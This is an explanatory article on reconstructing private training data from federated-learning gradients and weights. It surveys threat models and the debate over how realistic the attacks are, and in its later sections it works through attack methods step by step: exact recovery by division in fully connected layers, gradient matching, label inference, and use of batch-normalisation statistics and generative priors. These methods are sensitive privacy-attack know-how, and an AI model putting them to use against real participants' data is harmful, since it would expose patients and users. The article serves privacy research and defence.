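# Reconstructing training data from model gradients and weights: the attacks and what they assume the attacker knows

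## Gradients, weights and what an attacker may see

A reconstruction attack recovers individual training examples, exactly or approximately, from information that a machine learning model or its training reveals. The idea dates back at least to 2003, when Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that anyone who gets fairly accurate answers to enough statistical questions about a database can work out most of its private entries. Their result gave rise to differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change an algorithm's output. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, a large study of reconstruction from census figures later led the Census Bureau to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. In machine learning, the attacker starts from a model's gradients or weights instead of published statistics.

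Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, describe a project by the drug company Roche and two academic medical centres, one Swiss and one German. Together they held 512 brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis and wanted to train a single model to outline the lesions. Privacy rules made it hard to pool the scans, so each site trained a copy of a shared model on its own scans and sent the resulting weights to a central server. The server averaged the weights and returned the average for another round, for fifty rounds in total. No scan left its site, but the weights that did leave had been shaped by the scans. Hindawi and colleagues considered the remaining risk of reconstruction marginal because encryption and access controls kept outsiders away from the server, so they let the server receive each site's weights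 unaltered. Their reasoning concerns who can reach the weights and leaves open what someone who reached them could learn.

### What training computes

A neural network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. The loss is a single number for how wrong that output is on a training example. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. A training step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

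w ← w − ηg

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the step size. In practice g is the average gradient over a batch, a small set of examples that the computer processes together. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

The gradient depends on the examples in the batch, so it can expose them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) mentions one of the simplest cases, a model that classifies a message by adding up one weight for each word in it. In logistic regression, a standard model of this type, the gradient entry for a word is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability, y is the right answer (0 or 1) and x is the number of times the word occurs. The entry is zero for any word that does not occur, so the nonzero entries show which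 words the user typed, but not their order. McMahan and colleagues thought that the summed gradients of a large neural network would be harder to attack, but that attacks were still possible.

### One gradient or many steps

That remark about typed words is a footnote in the paper that introduced federated learning, by McMahan and colleagues at Google. They were thinking of phones, where what people type and photograph is useful for training but too sensitive to collect. In federated learning, the server sends the current weights to a selection of participants, each participant computes an update from its own records, and the server combines the updates into new weights. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the records it was computed from and will generally contain much less, but added that the strength of the privacy benefit depends on what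 is in the update. Most of the later dispute is about that qualification.

Updates come in two forms. In federated stochastic gradient descent (FedSGD), a participant puts all of its N records into one batch, computes one gradient and sends it. For a small digit-reading network that McMahan and colleagues tested, that means sending a list of 199,210 numbers. In federated averaging (FedAvg), a participant splits its records into batches of size B, makes E passes over them and takes a step after every batch, which comes to

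U = EN/B

steps before it sends anything. With 500 records, batches of 50 and 5 epochs, there are 10 batches per epoch and 50 steps in all. FedAvg exists to save communication, and McMahan and colleagues found that it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

The two forms give an attacker quite different material. After FedAvg the server can subtract the old weights from the new ones, and if the participant used plain gradient steps the difference is

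w_U − w_0 = −η(g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(U−1))

The server knows w_0, the weights it sent out, so it can test a guess about the records behind g_0. It never receives the intermediate weights at which the participant computed g_1 and the later gradients. To test a guess about the last batch, an attacker would need the weights at that point, which depend on all the earlier batches. In the example with 500 records, the attacker has only the total of fifty gradients.

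In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) complain that attack papers often assume a participant takes a single step on a single batch, whereas participants in practical systems send the combined result of many steps. In the multiple sclerosis project, for example, each round consisted of one local epoch, which the software fixed at 250 batches, so every update was the sum of 250 steps. The German centre had only 28 scans for training and validation, so each of its training scans entered the same update several times.

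### Who is in a position to see what

The survey *SoK* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 107 publications and found that the central server is the main attacker in them. The server is in the best position to attack because, unless something prevents it, it receives each participant's gradient or multi-step update separately and knows who sent it. A passive server, which papers call honest-but-curious, follows the protocol and only analyses what it receives. An active server changes the model or the protocol so that updates reveal more. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes hospital federations as settings where the sites are supposed to trust one another and the worry is that an intruder has compromised an honest server.

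Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, lets the server see only the sum of many participants' updates. Participants can already see roughly the same thing without the protocol. A hospital that keeps the shared model from two successive rounds can subtract one from the other to get the combined update of everyone who took part. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that the hospital could attack this combined update in the same way as a server would, though with more participants' gradients mixed in. The mixing gives more protection in a larger federation. One phone's update is hard to pick out among thousands, but in a federation of three sites, a site that subtracts its own contribution is left with a blend of only two others.

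Outsiders see less of the training, but they sometimes have the whole trained model. Anyone who downloads a published model has its final weights, while someone who can only send it inputs sees just its outputs. If a company keeps retraining a model on new data, a customer may have access to the versions before and after an update. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Updates-Leak, an attack that uses this access. The attacker trains many imitation models, updates each with known data, and uses the resulting changes in output to learn how to reconstruct the data that caused a given change.

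### Attacks that resemble reconstruction

Several other privacy attacks use the same material. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. A simple version computes the model's loss on the record and answers yes if the loss is below the average for training examples. The answer alone can do harm, as in NIST's example of a medical study of people with a rare disease. Wen and colleagues call membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. In principle, an attacker could reconstruct training data by running membership inference on every possible record, but a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has about 10^7,398 possible versions, so the attacker needs a way to narrow the search.

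Model inversion starts from a trained classifier and a class, such as "cat". The attacker adjusts an input until the model is as confident as possible that it belongs to the class. The result is typically a representative image of the class, a sort of average cat, and NIST says the method cannot directly reconstruct the training data. Wen and colleagues nevertheless include model inversion among the reconstruction attacks they test, so the literature does not use the term "reconstruction" consistently. The distinction between a representative image and training data is also less clear in face recognition, because if each class is one person, a typical image of the class resembles that person.

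An attacker may not need gradients or weights to extract training data from a generative language model. A model prompted with the opening words of a passage from its training data sometimes outputs the rest, including email addresses and phone numbers. NIST reports that some models reveal email addresses at rates above 8%, although they may attach an address to the wrong person. Extraction by prompting works on text that the model has memorised and can be induced to output. Gradient inversion, which reconstructs inputs from a gradient or update, does not depend on such memorisation, because the gradient is computed directly from the records in the batch.

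### What the attacker knows beforehand

An attack's success depends on what the attacker already has or knows, as well as on what the attacker sees. Du and colleagues sort the assumptions in the gradient inversion literature into six levels.

| Level | What the attacker has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Basic information | The update, the model, the dimensions of the data and the number of records | What an ordinary server holds |
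| 1. Common priors | General regularities of such data | Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike |
| 2. Data distribution | Data similar to the participant's | A public collection of faces, on which to train a generator of faces |
| 3. Client training details | Learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, optimiser | Enough to simulate the participant's steps |
| 4. Batch-normalisation statistics | Means and variances of the network's internal activations on the batch | Figures that a participant uploads along with its gradient |
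| 5. Malicious behaviour | The power to alter the model or the protocol | Weights that the server has rewritten to isolate one record |

Du and colleagues order the levels by how easily they think a server could satisfy each assumption in practice, not by how much each one helps the attacker. They regard levels 0 and 1 as realistic. They regard levels 2 to 4 as strong because participants need not supply that information, though an attacker may sometimes approximate it. They consider level 5 unrealistic because participants could notice the tampering.

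How much an attacker knows varies between federations, and a single scale hides this. Du and colleagues expect participants to keep their training details private. In the multiple sclerosis project, however, all sites used one configuration with shared settings, so the coordinator knew the learning rate and the number of batches. The sites also shared "fingerprints" of their data, with image sizes, voxel spacings and intensity characteristics, and the Roche team, whose platform the project used, had 149 scans of the same kind in-house. An attacker in the coordinator's position would have had level 3 from the start and much of level 2. Hatamizadeh and colleagues similarly assume that, in medical federations generally, an intruder on the server gets the configuration files and any batch-normalisation statistics stored there.

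Carletti and colleagues divide the field more finely, into eight threat models. Some have a passive server, with or without auxiliary knowledge, and others an active server, with or without surrogate data (a stand-in dataset that resembles the participants' own). They take active servers more seriously than Du and colleagues do, because some recent attacks change the model in ways that are hard to detect.

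### How researchers measure success

A researcher who stages an attack has the original data and can measure how closely the reconstruction matches it. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches of the two images. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a network already trained on visual tasks and measures the distance between their internal features, so a lower score means a closer match. Exact match counts the items the attack recovered perfectly, which suits text and tables because a single wrong digit makes an account number incorrect. Shi, Kotevska and colleagues (2024) observe in *Dealing Doubt* that researchers generally count an attack on a batch as successful if it recovers at least one image.

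The image similarity scores are poor guides to privacy. In *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) attacked 14 image classifiers and had five people judge whether each reconstruction was recognisable. They then ranked the classifiers by how much they leaked, once using the human judgements and once using each score. The rank correlation with the human judgements was 0.29 for SSIM and 0.40 for LPIPS, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some classifiers that looked safe according to the scores leaked recognisable images.

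Errors in the other direction happen too. Du and colleagues reconstructed photographs of clocks and recovered the outline of the clock but not the correct time. In other pictures, they recovered the background but not the numbers and lettering. Using human judges does not necessarily solve this problem. Sun and colleagues had annotators name the kind of object in the picture for the 14 classifiers, and somebody who correctly answers "clock" may still not know what time it showed. Sun and colleagues accept that the private part of an image depends on the task; in a picture used for counting objects, it might be the number of objects. Du and colleagues treat an image with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable, but this cut-off is rough because LPIPS follows human judgement only loosely.

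A real attacker has no original to compare with, so they cannot compute any of these scores. If they extract a plausible face or row from a patient table, they still need another way to tell whether it belongs to a real person.

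## Three views of what the attacks show

Hardly anyone disputes that the published attacks work in the settings where they were tested, but researchers disagree about what a hospital or a phone company should conclude from them. Those who take the precautionary view would handle updates and weights with the same care as the data they came from. Those who take the practical view think the danger arises only under conditions that working systems seldom meet. Those who take the worst-case view care less about how realistic an attacker is than about whether a defence would stop the strongest attacker anyone can describe. Some papers support two of these views.

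### The precautionary view

In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) disputed an earlier claim about federated learning, that updates enhance privacy because they are short-lived and narrowly focused. Their attacker is a passive server that may store each participant's updates separately and process them as it likes. An update is short-lived only if the server deletes it, which the participant can't easily check. If anyone keeps a copy, future methods may succeed on it where today's fail. Geiping and colleagues did not spell out this argument about stored updates, but they described their own attack as probably only a first step towards stronger ones.

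Later work gives that expectation some support. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) put the limit of the known attacks at batches of 100. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks on large batches, on several rounds of updates together and on language models. Compressing gradients before sending them had seemed to stop attacks while keeping the model accurate, but in *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) broke such defences with a model trained on auxiliary data to reconstruct inputs from gradients. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reported both that existing attacks were impractical when participants update their batch-normalisation statistics and that their own new attack worked in that setting.

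Du and colleagues wrote that a passive server could use equation-solving methods, which compute inputs directly from the gradient, to recover only one image, and only from a shallow model. In the most recent case, Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) recovered 94 to 100% of the photographs in batches of up to 128 from a passive position. Their paper, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, concludes that earlier work underestimated the leakage. The method removes one of the limits that Du and colleagues described, but not all of them. It still needs a single gradient and a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every input value feeds every neuron.

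Holders of the precautionary view also count successes differently, treating an attack that exposes only a few records as a privacy failure. When Geiping and colleagues attacked the averaged gradient of 100 images, most of the results were unrecognisable but a few were not, and they concluded that averaging had failed to protect privacy. The promise that data never leaves the device is made to each participant, so protecting most of them is not enough. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats an attack that consistently recovers a tenth of the records as a serious threat, though much less of one if the attacker cannot tell which reconstructions are correct. People can judge a reconstructed photograph by looking at it, but rows of numbers are much harder to judge by eye, which had encouraged a belief that tables are safer. Diana and colleagues challenge that belief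 with an attack that certifies the records it recovers.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, argue that nothing in the design of federated learning stops an update from revealing data, so it is misleading to market the method as a way of minimising data. They want dedicated protection switched on by default. Geiping and colleagues note that differential privacy and secure aggregation can be costly, which gives companies an economic incentive to use only the basic method. *ARES* (2026), which presents an active attack on large batches, also warns of "a false sense of privacy".

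Boenisch and colleagues write that plain federated learning gives users no privacy advantage without other defences. That seems too strong, because a server that has to mount an attack, which may fail, still has less access to users' photographs than a server that stores them.

### The practical view

Du and colleagues call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They object that many experiments assume a single training step and give the attacker extra knowledge, and that some use networks specially initialised or designed to make reconstruction easier. Each condition may be reasonable in a laboratory, but an experiment's result applies to a real system only if that system meets all the experiment's conditions at once, and in their view few systems do.

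Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, reach a related conclusion. Attacks that adjust a guess until its gradient matches the real one need no special help, but they perform poorly under common training settings. Attacks that use a generative model depend on a pre-trained generator, a stock of similar data, or a network that uses the sigmoid function, which modern networks rarely do. Equation-solving attacks work well, but Guo and colleagues associate them with an active server, whose tampering they think participants can easily detect. Good reconstructions therefore require an attacker in an unrealistic position. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's later attack is a counterexample to the claim about equation-solving attacks, within the limits already mentioned.

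Those who hold the practical view also dispute the argument from progress. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic method of matching gradients has hardly changed in seven years. They attribute most of the apparent gains to easier conditions, such as simpler networks, smaller images, altered models or a pre-trained image model that supplies information missing from the gradient. They think the method has stalled because, as networks grow deeper and batches richer, many different inputs produce similar gradients, which no longer contain enough information to identify the real one. If they are right, an attacker gains little by storing updates, because future methods will face the same ambiguity.

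Valadi and colleagues compare this with research on poisoning, in which participants send harmful updates to spoil the shared model. A re-evaluation of poisoning attacks found that several reputed to be highly effective did much less damage under realistic conditions. They argue that a worst-case stress test is useful but does not estimate the risk in production.

Overestimating the risk also does harm. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights might contain sensitive information and that gradient inversion, though difficult, could expose it. According to Valadi and colleagues, this is why the project was not extended. They add that Swedish officials have since become more open to such methods, provided that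 someone assesses the specific risks. The case shows that uncertainty about the risk can keep a project from continuing, but it doesn't show that the authority was wrong. The pilot used tabular data, while Valadi and colleagues studied images and leave open whether their conclusions apply to other data. They also warn that false reassurance is harmful.

This side therefore proposes light defences. Du and colleagues would rather participants take more local steps, mix in public samples or round the numbers they send than use a heavy defence that spoils the model. Guo and colleagues recommend larger batches, several local steps, more complicated networks and checking the model when it arrives. They write that users who take these measures need not worry about "current" methods, though the precautionary side would stress that this does not cover future attacks.

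### The worst-case view

In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) study an informed attacker, who has the released weights, the training algorithm and every training record except the target. They call this attacker "powerful, albeit unrealistic" but defend the choice on two grounds.

One is that protection carries over from strong attackers to weak ones. Let K be everything the informed attacker knows, let K′ be some part of it, and let S be the best success rate that any attack can reach with given knowledge. Then

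S(K′) ≤ S(K)

because an attacker who knows K can always ignore the surplus and run the weaker attacker's method. A defence that keeps S(K) low therefore keeps S(K′) low for every K′, and the defender no longer has to guess what an intruder might have found in a configuration file. Balle and colleagues apply the same reasoning to secrecy. They regard hiding the training algorithm as bad practice, and think it naive to assume that a determined attacker will never extract the weights from a product.

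Their other reason is that differential privacy already assumes such an attacker. Its guarantee concerns one record while all the others stay fixed, which matches the position of an attacker who knows every other record. This allows a proof, which the argument needs because S(K) is low only when no possible attack does well. If one informed attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

The inequality covers only attackers whose knowledge is part of K, and Balle and colleagues' attacker sees the finished weights but not the gradients computed during training. A server in federated learning knows fewer of the records but sees each participant's updates, so its knowledge is not simply a subset of that attacker's. It therefore matters where the defender adds the noise. Boenisch and colleagues note that if participants rely on the server to add it, a dishonest server can extract the data first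 or leave the noise out.

A system that is safe against an informed attacker is also safe against attackers who know less. But a successful attack by an informed attacker doesn't show that a less informed one could do the same, so holders of the precautionary view cannot use it as direct evidence about ordinary attackers.

### Where the views are compatible

Much of the disagreement disappears once the scope of each claim is clear. Valadi and colleagues exclude attacks with learned priors and do not claim that gradients are free of private information. They also warn that common medical imaging set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable. Geiping and colleagues conclude that only provable differential privacy guarantees security, which is close to the worst-case view. Balle and colleagues agree with the practical side that most real attackers are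 weaker than the attacker they model.

A hospital could act on all three views without contradiction. It could restrict access to updates as strictly as access to scans, expect a passive attack on its own configuration to fail, and still add noise calibrated to an informed attacker. The views conflict when the noise makes the model less accurate. Geiping and colleagues thought that differential privacy reduces accuracy significantly, whereas Balle and colleagues found that stopping reconstruction takes much less noise than hiding whether a record was in the training set. If the noise needed for protection barely reduces accuracy, there is little reason to argue about how realistic the attacker is.

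### The questions on which they part

The most direct disagreement is over whether ordinary training hides the inputs. Geiping and colleagues held that averaging over several images or several steps does not protect users, while Du, Guo, Valadi and their colleagues think that realistic training usually prevents a passive server from reconstructing the inputs. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks* (2025), Fan, Wang and colleagues replied to such sceptics that earlier attacks failed because of how they matched gradients, and reported accurate reconstructions under a test protocol based on published research and industry practice. The crux is whether the information is missing from the update or attackers have searched for it badly, because a better algorithm helps only in the second case.

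Views also differ on how far participants can trust the server. Boenisch and colleagues treat the server, including any rogue employee or outsider who controls it, as the party that people keep their data on their devices to guard against. Some of the practical advice also depends on settings that the server controls. The server chooses the network and may be able to demand smaller batches, so a safer design protects participants only if they trust whoever chose it. *TIGER* (2026), which attacks language models, treats the passive server as the more realistic case and says that participants may detect an active one if they can audit the model or the protocol. Diana and colleagues assume that participants apply whatever weights they receive without checking. Hospital engineers could perhaps run such an audit, but the owner of a phone that trains a keyboard model probably could not.

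A third question is how much of a reconstruction comes from the prior. In *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that a gradient is often insufficient without a prior, but that a server can learn one from the gradients it receives over many rounds. Valadi and colleagues object that attacks with priors do not separate what the prior supplied from what the gradient revealed. A face generator, for example, will produce a face whatever the update contains. The problem is worse for final weights, because a gradient concerns one batch, while an attacker with only the final weights has to undo the whole of training. It is unclear whether an attacker can identify a record from those weights without outside information.

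How often attackers know the starting weights, or most of the data, is partly an empirical question. Balle and colleagues list three ways to learn the starting weights: the developer fixed the random seed in public code, the developer began from a public model, or the attacker took part in federated training. None of these situations is unusual, but Balle and colleagues don't claim that attackers commonly know every record but one. The frequency of such knowledge hardly matters for designing a defence, but anyone assessing the risk to an unprotected model needs to estimate it.

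Finally, the views differ on how unlikely an attack must be before an organisation may ignore it. Balle and colleagues call the threshold for a successful reconstruction a policy question, which depends on how much leakage would seriously harm the person concerned. An acceptable probability is also hard to set, because participants send many updates. The multiple sclerosis project ran for fifty rounds. If an attack had a 1% chance of success in each round, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The rounds are probably not independent, since an attack that fails in one round will often fail in the next, so the true figure could be much lower.

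## How inputs are recovered from a single gradient

The difficulty of reconstruction depends heavily on the kind of layer that receives the private data. If that layer is fully connected, an attacker with the gradient of a single record can recover the record exactly by division. Most image classifiers begin with other kinds of layer, so attackers usually have to search for an image whose gradient matches the one they have.

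### Division in a fully connected layer

A fully connected layer multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W and adds a list of constants b, the biases, one for each neuron:

z = Wx + b

Training requires knowing how the loss L would change if the output of neuron i rose slightly. That number is the neuron's error signal, δ_i. Input value x_j reaches neuron i only through the weight W_ij, so the gradient entries are

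∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j

∂L/∂b_i = δ_i

In a fully connected layer with biases, the gradient of a neuron's weight on input x_j, computed on one example, is the neuron's error signal times x_j. The gradient of the neuron's bias is the error signal itself. A participant sends both gradients, so the attacker can recover x_j by dividing the first by the second. This requires only that at least one neuron in the layer has a nonzero error signal. The attacker doesn't need the label or any knowledge of the other layers.

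If a layer has two neurons, the input (2, −1, 3) and the error signals 0.5 and −0.2, its weight gradient has one row per neuron, (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6). Dividing the first row by 0.5 or the second by −0.2 gives the input. The attacker gets these error signals from the bias gradient. Without biases, each row would still be a multiple of the input, so an attacker could recover everything in a photograph except its overall brightness.

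If the batch also contains a second input, (0, 4, 1), with error signals 0.5 and 0.1, the gradients of the two inputs add up. The first row becomes (1, 1.5, 2) and the first bias entry becomes 1, so division returns (1, 1.5, 2), which is the average of the two inputs and matches neither. (Training normally averages over the batch instead of adding, but that halves both the row and the bias entry, so the quotient is unchanged.) The second row gives (−0.4, 0.6, −0.5) divided by −0.1, or (4, −6, 5), which is twice the first input minus the second. Both results lie on the straight line through the two real inputs, so the attacker learns that line but not where on it the inputs are.

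If the second input had produced no error signal at the first neuron, the division would have returned the first input exactly. This can happen by chance in networks that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, because a neuron passes back no error signal when ReLU sets its output to zero. Active servers alter the model to make this happen.

The observation goes back to Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*. They re-examined a 2015 system by Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov, in which participants trained a network together without pooling their data, and pointed out that an honest-but-curious server might still learn the data. Geiping and colleagues credit them with proving that recovery is possible for a single neuron or a single linear layer. To prevent this, Phong and colleagues proposed homomorphic encryption,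 which lets a server add encrypted gradients without being able to read them.

Geiping and colleagues extended the proof to stacks of fully connected layers. The attacking server divides the weight gradient of a layer that has biases by its bias gradient, which gives that layer's input. Because the server knows the weights, it can then compute the error signals of the layer before, divide that layer's weight gradient by them, and continue backwards to the original record. The division works wherever the fully connected layer sits in the network, but it recovers only the input to that layer. In a typical image classifier, the fully connected layer comes last, after many convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture. Division there returns processed features, and the server still has to work out which picture produced them.

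### Gradient matching

The alternative is to guess the picture and check the guess against the gradient. A passive server can do this because it has the weights it sent out and the gradient g it received.

1. Start with a random image x′ of the right size and a guess at its label.
2. Run x′ through the network and compute the gradient g(x′) that it would have produced.
3. Measure the distance between g(x′) and g.
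4. Work out how the distance would change if each pixel changed, and shift the pixels a little in the direction that reduces it.
5. Repeat from the second step until the distance stops falling.

Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights, whereas gradient matching holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data.

For example, suppose a model with one weight and no bias predicts wx, where w is 1 and the correct answer is 0. With the loss ½(wx)², the gradient is wx², which equals x² here. A participant whose record is x = 2 sends the gradient 4. The attacker guesses 1, which gives a gradient of 1 and a squared distance of (1 − 4)² = 9. The slope of that distance is −12, so subtracting 0.05 times the slope raises the guess to 1.6 and cuts the distance to about 2.1. The next step raises the guess to 2.06 and cuts the distance to 0.06, and after a few more steps the guess settles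 at 2.

Papers usually credit the method to Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, although Geiping and colleagues found the same objective in a 2018 paper by Zhibo Wang and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues searched for the image and the label together:

minimise ‖g(x′, y′) − g‖² over x′ and y′

The attack reconstructed images of handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs and faces. The reconstructions had a mean squared error below 0.03 on pixel values between 0 and 1, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier method, and most looked almost identical to the originals. The attack worked on batches of up to eight images and at resolutions up to 64 by 64 pixels. It also recovered sentences from a language model's gradients.

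A batch's gradient is an average over its images, so it doesn't depend on their order, and a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good orderings. This made the search converge too slowly when it adjusted all the images at once, so Zhu and colleagues adjusted them one at a time.

The attack needs no prior knowledge of the data, as they stressed, but they had also made the network easier to attack. Its weights were random, as they are at the start of training. They had removed the strides, which make convolutional layers skip positions and so shrink the picture, and had replaced ReLU with the smooth sigmoid function. The fourth step of the procedure takes the slope of a gradient, which is itself a slope, so it works better with a function whose slope changes smoothly than with ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1. Accounts of the network differ. The paper names ResNet-56, a deep network, while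 Geiping and colleagues describe one with four layers, and Valadi and colleagues say that the public code attacked simple networks such as LeNet, a small early classifier.

### Reading the label from the gradient

Searching for the label turned out to be unnecessary. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that a single record's gradient gives it away. A classifier turns its output scores into probabilities p_i, one per class, and with the usual cross-entropy loss the error signal of output i is

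p_i − 1 for the correct class, and p_i for every other class

Only the correct class has a negative error signal. If the classifier gives three classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and the third is correct, the error signals are 0.2, 0.7 and −0.9. Each class's row of the weight gradient is its error signal times the values from the previous layer. After ReLU or a sigmoid those values are never negative, so only the row for the correct class has negative entries.

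Zhao and colleagues found the right label in all 1,000 runs on randomly initialised LeNets, with images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Zhu and colleagues' joint search for image and label found the right label in 79 to 90% of runs, depending on the data. Fixing the label left only the image to search for, and the reconstructions improved. Zhao and colleagues' method needed a separate gradient for every example, which a server doesn't get from a batch, but most later attacks either assume known labels or begin with some version of this label-recovery step.

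### Direction and smoothness

Gradients shrink as a network learns, because it already handles most examples well. Geiping and colleagues argued that the length of a gradient mainly reflects how far training has progressed, whereas its direction carries much of the information about the image. They therefore compared only directions:

minimise 1 − cos(g(x′), g) + α TV(x′)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths. Total variation (TV) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the TV term favours smooth images over speckled ones. α sets the weight of that term. The attack assumes the label is known. It also uses Adam instead of L-BFGS, the optimiser in the earlier attacks, because Adam handles the jumps in ReLU networks better.

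Most papers from this point on report PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which restates mean squared error (MSE) in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is −10 log₁₀(MSE), so 20 dB means an MSE of 0.01, and each extra 10 dB divides the MSE by ten. On 32 by 32 images and a trained ResNet, the older attack averaged 6.9 dB and the new one 14.0 dB. The older attack did better on an untrained LeNet like the one in the public code, with 46.3 dB against 18.0 dB, and the near-perfect early reconstructions depended on the network being untrained.

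Geiping and colleagues also changed one component of their attack at a time. On a trained ResNet-18, the full attack averaged 20.1 dB over ten images. Switching to the squared distance lowered the average to 15.1 dB, and switching to L-BFGS lowered it to 5.1 dB, but removing the smoothness term lowered it only to 20.0 dB. In that test, the smoothness prior contributed almost nothing, and the improvement came from a better search.

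They then reconstructed single photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, using the gradients of a trained ResNet-152. Two photographs of tench, a kind of fish, came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. Some reconstructions drifted towards features typical of the class, and many objects appeared in the wrong place or twice. Their well-known reconstruction of a batch of 100 used much smaller images, from CIFAR-100, and they displayed the five most recognisable.

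### Batch-normalisation statistics

By 2021 nobody had reconstructed ImageNet photographs well from a batch of more than one. Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, did so with extra evidence. If a participant sends its batch-normalisation statistics along with its gradient, the attacker can require the guess to reproduce them. The added term, summed over the layers l, is

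Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x′) − μ_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x′) − σ²_l‖ )

where μ_l and σ²_l are the real means and variances and the versions with x′ are those of the guess. The rest of the objective consisted of the squared-distance type of gradient match, the smoothness term, a penalty on large pixel values and a term that compared several searches. Yin and colleagues had noticed that searches from different random starts ended at different pictures, with the right objects in slightly different positions. They ran eight at once, lined up the results and pulled each search towards the average.

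One attack recovered photographs of 224 by 224 pixels from the gradients of a ResNet-50, in batches of 8 to 48. It inferred the labels for a whole batch by picking the classes with the most negative entries in the last layer's gradient. This was about 98% accurate even for 96 images, but it assumed that no two images in a batch shared a label. For a batch of eight, pure noise had an average LPIPS score of 1.35, where lower is better, and matching the gradient alone reduced this to 0.92. The full method scored 0.48 with the batch's own statistics and 0.63 with the averages stored in the network. The attack of Geiping and colleagues scored 0.75 on the same task.

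For the largest batches, they tested whether each reconstruction could be matched to its original photograph by finding the most similar image in the original dataset. In batches of 48, the match was correct for about 28% of images, and for nearly twice as many when they chose the images with the largest gradient in each class. That is striking for such a large batch, but the test assumes the attacker has a collection that contains the original. A server without one would have only the blurred reconstruction to judge from.

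The choice of network also helped. Yin and colleagues mostly used a ResNet-50 with a strong feature extractor trained without labels, and they fine-tuned only the last layer. The average PSNR was 12.9 dB with this network, 11.8 dB with an ordinary ResNet-50, and 10.7 dB with a ResNet-18.

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *GIFD* that most federated systems do not transmit these statistics. But some systems share running averages, which mix the current batch with earlier ones. Valadi and colleagues point out that the server can undo the mixing because it knows the previous average and the proportions. With the common default of 90% old and 10% new, the current batch's mean is (new average − 0.9 × old average) / 0.1.

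### Searching within a generative model

Another way to rule out implausible guesses is to search only among pictures that a generative model can produce. Such a model turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image G(z). The attacker keeps the gradient-matching objective but adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

minimise D(g(G(z)), g) over z

D is whichever distance the attacker has chosen. Using a generator can greatly reduce the number of values the attacker has to find: one early generator takes 100 numbers, whereas a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values. But the generator may be unable to produce the private image.

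Jeon and colleagues dealt with this in two stages, first finding the best code and then adjusting the generator's weights separately for each image. Their image generator was StyleGAN2, trained on ImageNet. They attacked an untrained ResNet-18 with batches of four 64-by-64-pixel images, and assumed the attacker knew the labels. Searching over pixels, as Geiping and colleagues did, gave an average of 13.8 dB, searching over codes gave 14.3 dB, and the two stages together gave 15.6 dB. Adding batch-normalisation statistics to the pixel search gave 15.5 dB, so in this test the statistics helped about as much as the generator. Using the generator and the statistics together gave an average of 16.3 dB.

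Fang and colleagues avoided retraining the generator for every picture. A generator builds an image in layers, and after finding a good code they searched the intermediate results of successive layers, staying within a small distance of where the previous search had ended. From these they kept the picture whose gradient matched best. They compared five attacks on single 64 by 64 images and an untrained ResNet-18, without batch-normalisation statistics:

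| Attack | ImageNet photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | 17.1 dB | 15.4 dB |
| Yin and colleagues | 16.5 dB | 14.9 dB |
| Li and colleagues (latent code only) | 13.4 dB | 15.1 dB |
| Jeon and colleagues | 17.5 dB | 20.2 dB |
| Fang and colleagues | 20.1 dB | 21.3 dB |

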